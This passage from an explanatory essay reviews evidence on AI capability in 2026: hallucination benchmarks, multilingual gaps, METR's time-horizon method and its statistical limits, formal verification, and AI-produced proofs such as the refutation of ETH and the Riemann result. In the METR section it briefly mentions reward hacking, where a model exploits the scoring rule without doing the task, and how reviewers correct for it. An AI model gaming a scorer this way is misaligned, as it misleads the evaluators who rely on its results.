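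The Decoder reported a rate of 55% for Claude Fable 5, which put it in the middle of the models compared. The model still led the benchmark, mainly because it got more questions right, not because it guessed less. Knowing more facts and recognising the limits of one's knowledge appear to be separate skills.

A model can have a higher hallucination rate than another and still make fewer false statements. Suppose one model gets 50% of questions right and answers 60% of the rest wrongly, so it makes a false statement on 30% of all questions. A second model gets 65% right and answers 70% of the rest wrongly, which comes to 24.5% of all questions. The second model is wrong less often overall, but its users have more reason to distrust it on questions where it lacks the answer.

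Anthropic also tests whether a model points out a false assumption in the user's question. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, from the same digest of Anthropic's results, reports honesty rates of 80.0% for Mythos Preview, 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A one-in-five failure rate would be far too high for a lawyer or a doctor, although Anthropic made the questions deliberately hard.

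### Less-resourced languages

Models learn mostly from text in a few languages, mainly English. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on the same 11,829 exam questions in 29 languages. Scores were up to 24.3 percentage points lower in languages with little training text than in well-resourced ones. A country's schools and courts can't rely on a system that is much less accurate in their own language.

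Translated exams usually cover topics that people have written about in English. In a harder test called ECLeKTic, models answer questions in one language about facts that Wikipedia covers only in another. Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of these questions wrongly and chose "unsure" for 55.2%, so it got at most about a third right. It gave the fewest wrong answers of the models that Anthropic compared, and its "unsure" answers show that a model can decline to guess. But someone who speaks Korean and French can usually explain in one language what they learned in the other, while the model's knowledge seems to stay partly tied to the language it was learned in. Most of the languages in ECLeKTic are widely used, so performance in languages such as Yoruba or Quechua could be worse.

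### Comparisons with professional writers

There is much less evidence about prose quality. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the two models communicate more clearly than earlier ones. This doesn't show how they compare with the best human writers, which is the standard for superintelligence.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) came closer to meeting that standard. Writers trained at top creative writing programmes competed with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Readers then compared pairs of passages without knowing who or what had written them. The readers were creative writing students, whom the study counted as experts, and members of the public.

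When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, the expert readers strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for quality, where 1 means no preference and lower numbers favour the human. The public had mixed opinions. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors, the experts preferred the AI writing, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style.

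The reversal suggests that much of what experts disliked about AI prose was a default style that further training can remove. But the trained model had an existing author to copy, and it was much better at matching the style than at improving on the quality of the human passages. A 450-word passage also doesn't need a plot that stays coherent over 300 pages or an argument that withstands hostile review. Book editors spend months on those problems, and short blind comparisons don't test whether a model could solve them.

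## Coding: how long a task an AI can finish

Software is easier to judge than prose because anyone can run a program and see whether it works. Developers also use automatic checks of this kind to train AI, which has driven large gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

An AI that was superintelligent at coding could design, build and maintain by itself what a large software company produces over years. Such a company works out what its customers need, divides the work among hundreds or thousands of engineers, and keeps the product running while attackers find security holes and its original developers leave. The best-known measure of coding ability, the time horizon, covers much smaller jobs.

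### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit, tests what AI systems can do without human help. It usually reports a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, ranging from questions that take a person about a second to projects that take more than 20 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the answer as pass or fail.

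METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. About four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long.

The AI agents get the same instructions and broadly the same tools, and they usually attempt each task six to eight times. METR first tests scaffolds on a small separate set of tasks so that a poor choice doesn't hold the model back. After the runs, software and human reviewers look for reward hacking, in which a model exploits the scoring rule without doing the intended job, and correct the affected scores.

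Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR's software finds the values of h and b that best match the model's passes and failures, giving less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones.

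A two-hour horizon measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### What the curve implies about reliability

METR originally gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Those two figures are enough to work out the whole curve. At 25 minutes the chance of success is 0.8, so:

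1 / (1 + (25/137)^b) = 0.8

(25/137)^b = 0.25

b = ln 0.25 / ln (25/137) ≈ 0.815

For a 99% chance of success, (t/137)^b has to equal 1/99, which gives:

t = 137 × (1/99)^(1/0.815) ≈ 0.49 minutes

According to the curve, then, GPT-5 would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than half a minute.

METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes for 50% success and about 1 hour 10 minutes for 80%. The same calculation then gives a b of about 0.59 and a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds. This would imply that Opus 4.6 is less dependable than GPT-5 on very easy tasks, even though its 50% horizon is five times as long. METR had changed its task set between the two measurements, but the more likely explanation is that the curve is unreliable so far from its middle.

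Models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them, which flattens the curve fitted to their success rates by task length. METR tested the effect by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over two hours. The implied 99% horizon would rise from 19 seconds to nearly four minutes.

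METR does not report a 99% horizon, partly because of this sensitivity. An accurate figure would also need many more tasks, most of them very short, which are hard to design and to time people on. A few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If the scoring program were broken for two tasks in a hundred, no model could reach 99%.

The 50% success rate that defines a horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts at a task would produce at least one success 97% of the time. In practice, repeated attempts help much less, because a model that fails a task once will often keep failing it.

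### From two seconds to a working week

The horizon has grown from seconds to many hours since 2019:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
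| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first three figures come from METR's original task set. Those from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced the larger set in January 2026. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% with the change of tasks, from about 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by making their curves too shallow. Before the correction, its first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14 and a half hours.

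From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. It has grown faster since 2023, doubling every 131 days on the January 2026 set.

By spring 2026 the tasks were too easy to measure the strongest models well. A model's horizon lies between the tasks it passes and the tasks it fails, so measuring it requires both, but none of the tasks took longer than 30 hours. Of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR had estimated at more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

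On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues with new tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some of the new tasks are also more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on new tasks that call for judgement.

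Progress has been faster than some specialists expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below roughly 40. By March, she considered that forecast much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The November result of a working week, or about 40 hours, is around the top of her original range.

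A thousand engineers at a software company put in about ten million hours over five years, 250,000 times as much as one person does in a week. The horizon would have to double about 18 times to grow from a week to that much work. If each doubling took 3.6 months, this would take about five and a half years, until around 2032.

This calculation is useful mainly for indicating the size of the gap. It assumes that the trend continues far beyond any task METR has measured, and it treats the work of a thousand people as one very long task for one person. METR, by contrast, would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand workers could each do one. A company's work falls between one long task and many separate short ones, since engineers work in parallel but their parts have to fit together.

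### How accurate the human times are

The measurement is weakest for long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. The January 2026 set has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had human timings for only five of them and used estimates for the other 26. A task may lack a human timing because nobody tried it or because nobody succeeded.

Even the human timings are rough. METR compared people's times on the same tasks and calculated that 80% of attempts were within about a factor of three of the task's true length. When a task's length was estimated without timing anyone, the factor was four. So a task that METR lists at 12 hours could easily take a typical expert 4 hours, or more than 36.

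The tasks that appear longest are more likely than others to be ones whose length METR overestimated, so a model that solves them gets too long a horizon. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated the trend back to zero error. This lowered the estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warned against relying on the exact figure, because in some of its simulations the extra error made no difference and in others it more than doubled the horizon.

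The choice of tasks has an even larger effect, because a few long tasks can add hours to the result. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons change by no more than 10%. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of tasks about making machine-learning code work better, which Opus 4.6 is especially good at. METR ran simple checks for contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in training data, and found no sign that the model had memorised these tasks. Anthropic also told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

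This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 hours (a working morning) to about 66 hours (more than a week and a half of full-time work). METR staff, including David Rein, warned on Twitter that the figure is very imprecise, as Understanding AI reported.

Some of the errors make models look worse than they are. METR uses only the times of people who succeeded, which makes hard tasks seem shorter than they would if failures counted. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47% but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR's times are all too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, but the growth rate stays the same.

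The trend could still be distorted if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best programmers, because those tasks would seem shorter than they would be for the people who did the easy ones. ErnestScribbler needed more data to test for this and asked METR for it.

### New hires and experienced employees

METR's experts, like the AI, see each task for the first time. An employee who has spent three years on a codebase knows why earlier colleagues made certain choices and which parts break easily. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelance contractor, and says its times are probably longer than a professional would need for equivalent work in their usual job.

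Suppose a new contractor needs eight hours to fix a bug and the engineer who maintains the program needs two. A model that can barely fix it has an eight-hour horizon on METR's scale, but it saves the engineer only two hours. This difference is likely to be greatest in large, old programs, which make up much of a software company's work.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they have complete instructions and an automatic score, and the agent does not have to ask a customer what they meant. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. Code can pass every test and still be too badly organised for a team to use. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons measured on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter.

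Many people have nevertheless read the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes. In January 2026, METR published a reply to several misreadings, written by its researcher Thomas Kwa. METR also states on the chart's web page that an eight-hour horizon would not allow AI to automate all jobs. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model could have a horizon of a week in one kind of work and a few minutes in another.

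### Is ten times longer always ten times harder?

On METR's chart, every tenfold increase takes up the same distance, so going from 3 minutes to 30 looks like the same amount of progress as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, checked whether such steps are equal progress for AI by reanalysing METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks.

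They used item-response theory, which testing experts developed to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. METR's curve can be written in a similar form, with a an ability score for the model and b the steepness:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − b · ln t

The formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced ln t with a flexible curve, fitted to the results and shared by all models. They also allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and the difficulties of similar tasks to be correlated.

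On their curve, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily again. The step from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

To check that the more flexible curve was not just fitting noise, they repeatedly fitted it to four fifths of the task groups and used it to predict results on the remaining fifth. It predicted results better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they used, though the improvement came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. METR had tried flexible curves before without success, probably because it fitted a separate one for each model.

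The flat stretch affects the history more than the newest systems, whose horizons are far beyond it. A rise from 4 to 15 minutes reflected only a small improvement in ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and when they plotted their ability scores on METR's scale, the points nearly matched METR's chart. So the chart seems to be a good record of how ability has grown, even where its number of minutes for a particular model is wrong.

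Their result also makes it risky to extend the trend, because difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate for tasks that take weeks or months. If there is another range of task lengths over which difficulty barely rises, models could get through it quickly without improving much. If difficulty rises faster instead, progress measured in hours would slow down even if ability kept growing at the same rate. Earlier in the year, METR itself had called the time a task takes humans a very imperfect proxy for how difficult it is for a model, and had named this proxy and the choice of tasks as the biggest sources of uncertainty.

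### Projects much longer than the horizon

In 2026, agents built some pieces of software that would each take people many weeks or months. Cotra mentions a web browser, a C compiler (which translates C code into processor instructions) and the port of a very large game. The results had flaws, but they were better than most forecasters expected and better than one would predict from the agents' horizons.

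Agents also ported Bun, a toolkit of about 500,000 lines of code for running JavaScript programs. Porting a program means rewriting it for a different programming language or type of machine while keeping its behaviour the same. At a hundred finished lines a day, one programmer would need about 20 years to write that much code from scratch.

This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because all these jobs came with an unusually complete description of the result. Bun's developers had already decided what the program should do and how its parts fit together, and anyone can run the original to see the right output for a given input. Agents can translate one part at a time and check each against the original. The C compiler and the browser had no original to copy, but the C language and the web have published standards, and results can be compared with those of other compilers and browsers.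 By METR's definition, a job that can be divided this easily is closer to many short tasks than to one very long one.

A new product has none of this. The people who first wrote Bun had to decide which features programmers would want and what to leave out, without being able to look up the answers. The port shows that AI can take over an enormous amount of programming once those decisions exist, but it is weaker evidence about whether AI could have made them.

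In another project, more than 1,000 subagents, copies of a model that each take on part of a larger job, built a prototype operating system. A lead agent usually assigns the parts and combines the results. An operating system is harder to divide than a port, because its parts share memory and hardware and a mistake in one can crash the others. Getting that many agents to produce a system that works at all is therefore evidence of coordination on the scale of a large company's engineering department.

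People supplied the goal, and the models could draw on half a century of textbooks and open-source operating systems in their training data. Unlike a prototype, a commercial operating system must work with thousands of devices and run programs from ten years ago, and its makers have to send out security fixes without breaking support for either. All of these projects are less than a year old, so none has been through the years of changes that make large programs hard to maintain.

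### Proofs that software is free of certain errors

Maintenance would be easier if AI could rule out whole classes of bugs in advance, which ordinary tests cannot do. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and a billion tests would cover almost none of them.

Formal verification covers every case with a mathematical proof. Someone first states in a formal language exactly what the program must do or must never do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the code meets this specification, and a proof checker, a fairly small program, checks each step. A model can make many mistakes without harm because the checker rejects faulty proofs.

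Engineers have rarely used formal verification because writing the proofs is so slow. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, which Anthropic published on 22 October 2026, reports that Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries of reusable code, in work done with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude found bugs and had to patch them before the proof could succeed.

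Human programmers had written the libraries, and the new proofs establish less than the seL4 proof, which shows that the code does what its full specification requires. One of the new proofs covers a library for RISC-V chips, which are processors with an open design. It shows that test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided they do only one thing at a time. The library could still give a wrong answer.

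Within those limits, the results are more dependable than a high benchmark score, because they hold for every input the proof covers and nobody has to trust the model. But a proof checker cannot check the specification itself. "Never reads memory that it does not own" is easy to state formally, but few companies could formally specify everything their customers expect from a word processor.

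## Mathematics: open problems solved by AI

In mathematics, the statement of the theorem usually serves as the specification, so a proof checker can verify whether an AI's proof is correct. Conditions for AI are better in mathematics than in any other domain, and in the autumn of 2026 AI solved several problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

To be superintelligent at mathematics, a system would have to outdo a whole field of well-organised mathematicians. Besides proving theorems, mathematicians decide which questions are worth asking, invent the concepts needed to state them, and explain the answers well enough for others to build on.

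### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

One of the clearest cases involves 3-SAT, a problem in theoretical computer science that asks whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition joins three true-or-false variables, or their opposites, with "or". For example, setting A and C to true satisfies both "A or B or not C" and "not A or C or D". With n variables there are 2^n combinations to try, or about 10^30 for a hundred.

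Researchers had found faster methods than trying every possibility, and the best took roughly 1.31^n steps, or 2^(0.39n). In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that such improvements have a limit. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps. An algorithm that takes 2^o(n) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than n, would refute ETH, because however small c is, the algorithm would need fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough.

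OpenAI announced such an algorithm on 26 October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives its running time. Apart from a factor that grows only polynomially with the size of the formula, it is:

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

The fraction log log n / √(log n) tends to zero, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it shrinks extremely slowly. Using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constants, it equals 1 for 65,536 variables and is still 0.5 for 2^256 variables, which is about 10^77. The algorithm therefore has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

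The algorithm's importance is theoretical. Researchers had used ETH, and a stronger version that must also be false if ETH is, to argue that many other problems are hard. For example, ETH implies that no method for finding k points that all connect to one another in a network of n points can do much better than checking every group of k. That may still be true, but ETH can no longer be used to support it. The algorithm also doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Whether P equals NP remains open.

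Anthropic's system had found its own algorithm ten days before OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model worked out the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words. Staff then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The paper's web page labels the text as mainly AI-generated and gives the level of human understanding as "some parts". Two companies' models solved the same 27-year-old problem in the same month, which suggests that neither result was a fluke.

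Both companies also produced proofs in Lean. OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper does, but Szeider confirmed that the formal statement is correct and that the bound still refutes ETH. OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, another leading theorist, to verify and study the proof.

People understood the result quickly once they knew of it. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, giving up the best running time for simplicity. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary proof of 18 pages. In a statement on AI use that Cook (2026) quotes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Mazor and Pass credit the main ideas to themselves but call ChatGPT "invaluable" for exploring definitions and approaches.

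### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is much older and far more famous. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the distribution of prime numbers to the zeros of a function (the inputs where it equals zero). He conjectured that all the zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. If he was right, the standard estimate of the number of primes up to X is never off by much more than √X.

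On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The account covers about six weeks, from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis on 16 November.

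The proof is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a similar statement about curves over finite number systems. Stepanov built an auxiliary function that vanishes many times at each point he wanted to count. A function of limited complexity can vanish only a limited number of times, which limits the number of points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. They considered chaining theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift imitating one degree of vanishing. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over numbers up to X, a step Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

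Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Still, an expert chose the problem and supplied the starting direction, so the proof is evidence of what a mathematician and an AI can do together. Claude had less guidance in an earlier attempt. According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked a research version of Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. On a second try, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half and found a partial result, a new lower bound.

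The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, which no referee could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why its users accepted the proof within a day:

- The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
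- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers accepted the export, including two that come with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker went through the full proof in less than 28 minutes. The checkers worked on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the source could not interfere with them.

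Understanding the argument will take much longer. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that the AI's version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of 'slop'". He expects the argument can be greatly simplified and plans to write it up properly, but he is still absorbing the mathematics himself.

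### Other proofs, and who did what

Three more results from the same autumn help show how far this ability extends. One is a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which implies that on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, from The Quantum Insider (2026), reports that a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture using an unreleased Anthropic model. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through and understood the proof.

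The other two are formalisations, which turn an existing human proof into one that a computer can check. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote under one researcher. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages, and formalising it exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

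| Result | Who chose the problem | Length of the work | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH refuted | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | 14 million tokens for Anthropic's core algorithm | Lean, and theorists who found simpler proofs |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | about six weeks, with Alpöge | Lean, with several independent checkers |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Physical Superintelligence | proof found on the third day | Lean and human experts |
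| Fermat's Last Theorem, formalised | Anthropic | 11 days | a proof checker |
| Classification of finite simple groups, formalised | Axiom Math | 24 days | a proof checker |

About a hundred mathematicians produced the classification over half a century. To formalise it, the agents had to make all the parts fit together with no gaps, an ability that a single clever proof does not show. This is close to the scale of organised work in the Google DeepMind bar, though the agents had the finished argument to follow.

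It can be hard to tell how much of a result is the AI's own work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for fluid flow in three dimensions can break down in finite time. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* puts the effort at about 10,000 agents over 88 hours, or about a hundred years of running time for a single agent. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the announcement raised questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician in the field, gave an account of how the work began that OpenAI denies.

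### How many problems the systems fail to solve

Companies announce the problems their models solve and rarely list the ones they fail to solve. The best available figure for failures comes from OpenAI's release of 6 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group corresponded to one problem, the model had some success on 9.3% of the problems.

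The true rate of complete solutions could be lower, because Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) notes that the results either solve a problem or make substantial progress on it. It could also be higher if some groups cover several problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so further attempts might well have solved more. ETH was settled less than three weeks later.

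OpenAI also chose the 4,000 problems. For a fairer estimate, outsiders would need to choose the problems beforehand and count every failure. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a step towards this. It is a public collection of unsolved research problems, with programs that check proposed answers. But it includes only problems whose answers a program can check, so even a perfect score would leave much of mathematics untested.

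Some famous problems may also have been easier than they looked. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that grew out of Paul Erdős's 1946 question about how many pairs of n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that the model used known tools in a new setting. Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, thought people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. Sutherland told Scientific American that a reputation for difficulty can discourage experts and students from working on a problem, and expected AI to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

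Selection probably accounts for many of the successes, but it explains the most famous one, the Riemann hypothesis, less well. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had named the problem as a test of dangerously advanced AI long before any system came near solving it. The problem also looked hard. Just before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected a solution around 2035, and Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, had predicted that people and AI together might solve it by 2050.

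### Why a proof checker helps so much

As with software, failed attempts do little harm when a checker can catch them. Without one, mathematicians would have had to judge Claude's 17 million lines themselves, with no quick way to tell a correct proof from a convincing mistake. Other subjects have no checker as good, so success in mathematics may not carry over to them.

Even in mathematics, some proofs are awkward to check formally. In the Computational Complexity post *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a proof whose mathematically interesting part was not too hard for Claude to formalise. The obstacle was a step so obvious that he had left it out of the written proof: that a computer can combine a few simple operations in a reasonable time. Stating this in full detail for an idealised computer is very laborious. Fortnow was explaining why OpenAI had no Lean proof of its result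 that random choices do not help programs with very little memory, but OpenAI released one before the post appeared.

A checker also doesn't assess whether a theorem is interesting. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, adds that experts still have to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. That was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because its formal statement was already in Mathlib. A new theory would come with new definitions, and people would have to judge whether those were right.

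### Solving and understanding

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but objected to AI companies treating famous problems as a benchmark. They said this harms mathematics because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Mathematicians have long valued hard problems partly for the ideas people develop while trying to solve them, and a proof that nobody can follow removes the problem without supplying those ideas.

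OpenAI has partly conceded the point. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that still has to be turned into understanding, and OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to do this. It had also drawn on advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study for its release of 6 October, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

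Fortnow gave less weight to complaints that the October papers were badly written, since early versions of human proofs are often unclear too. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow describes checking every step of a difficult new proof as a graduate student, then being unable to explain the intuition behind it. Fortnow really understood it only years later, by writing a different proof with a colleague. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding some other celebrated results and trusted the people who had read them.

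Mathematicians have had proofs they didn't fully understand before, but now the person who announces a proof may not fully understand it either. A human mathematician who proves a theorem can usually explain the main idea to a colleague, whereas Alpöge is still learning how parts of the Riemann proof work. People can also come to understand an AI proof quickly. ETH had simpler proofs within two days, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have unpacked the AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. A superintelligence would produce the short, clear version itself. In both of these cases people did much of the explaining, although AI helped Mazor and Pass, and Fortnow found Claude better at writing up proofs than OpenAI's unreleased model.

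There is less evidence about whether AI can build theories. After the unit-distance result in May, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Six months later, Alpöge credited Claude with steps that no expert would have expected, and the Lean and Mathlib communities looked forward to explanations of the proof's new ideas. Those ideas would amount to a theory if other mathematicians could use them on different problems, and it will take years to find out whether they can.

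People posed every problem in the table above. Choosing a good problem takes judgement, and a problem can be valuable even if its answer isn't what the proposer expected. Impagliazzo and Paturi's hypothesis was false, yet for 27 years it helped researchers connect the difficulty of hundreds of problems that had seemed unrelated. In 1999, no one could have used a proof checker to identify that value.

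## Experimental science: hypotheses, laboratories and new concepts

A computer can check most proofs quickly, but to find out whether a drug kills cancer cells, someone has to grow the cells, add the drug and wait. To count as superintelligent at experimental science, an AI would have to do in about one year what a whole research field does in ten, including the experiments.

Researchers read earlier work, form a hypothesis, design an experiment, run it, interpret the result and decide what to try next. AI has made the most progress in reading and forming hypotheses, which don't require a laboratory.

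### How Co-Scientist generates and ranks hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist does those two steps and also drafts experimental protocols. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and a group of agents built on Google's Gemini models works on it. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe six specialised agents, with a seventh that divides the computing power among them:

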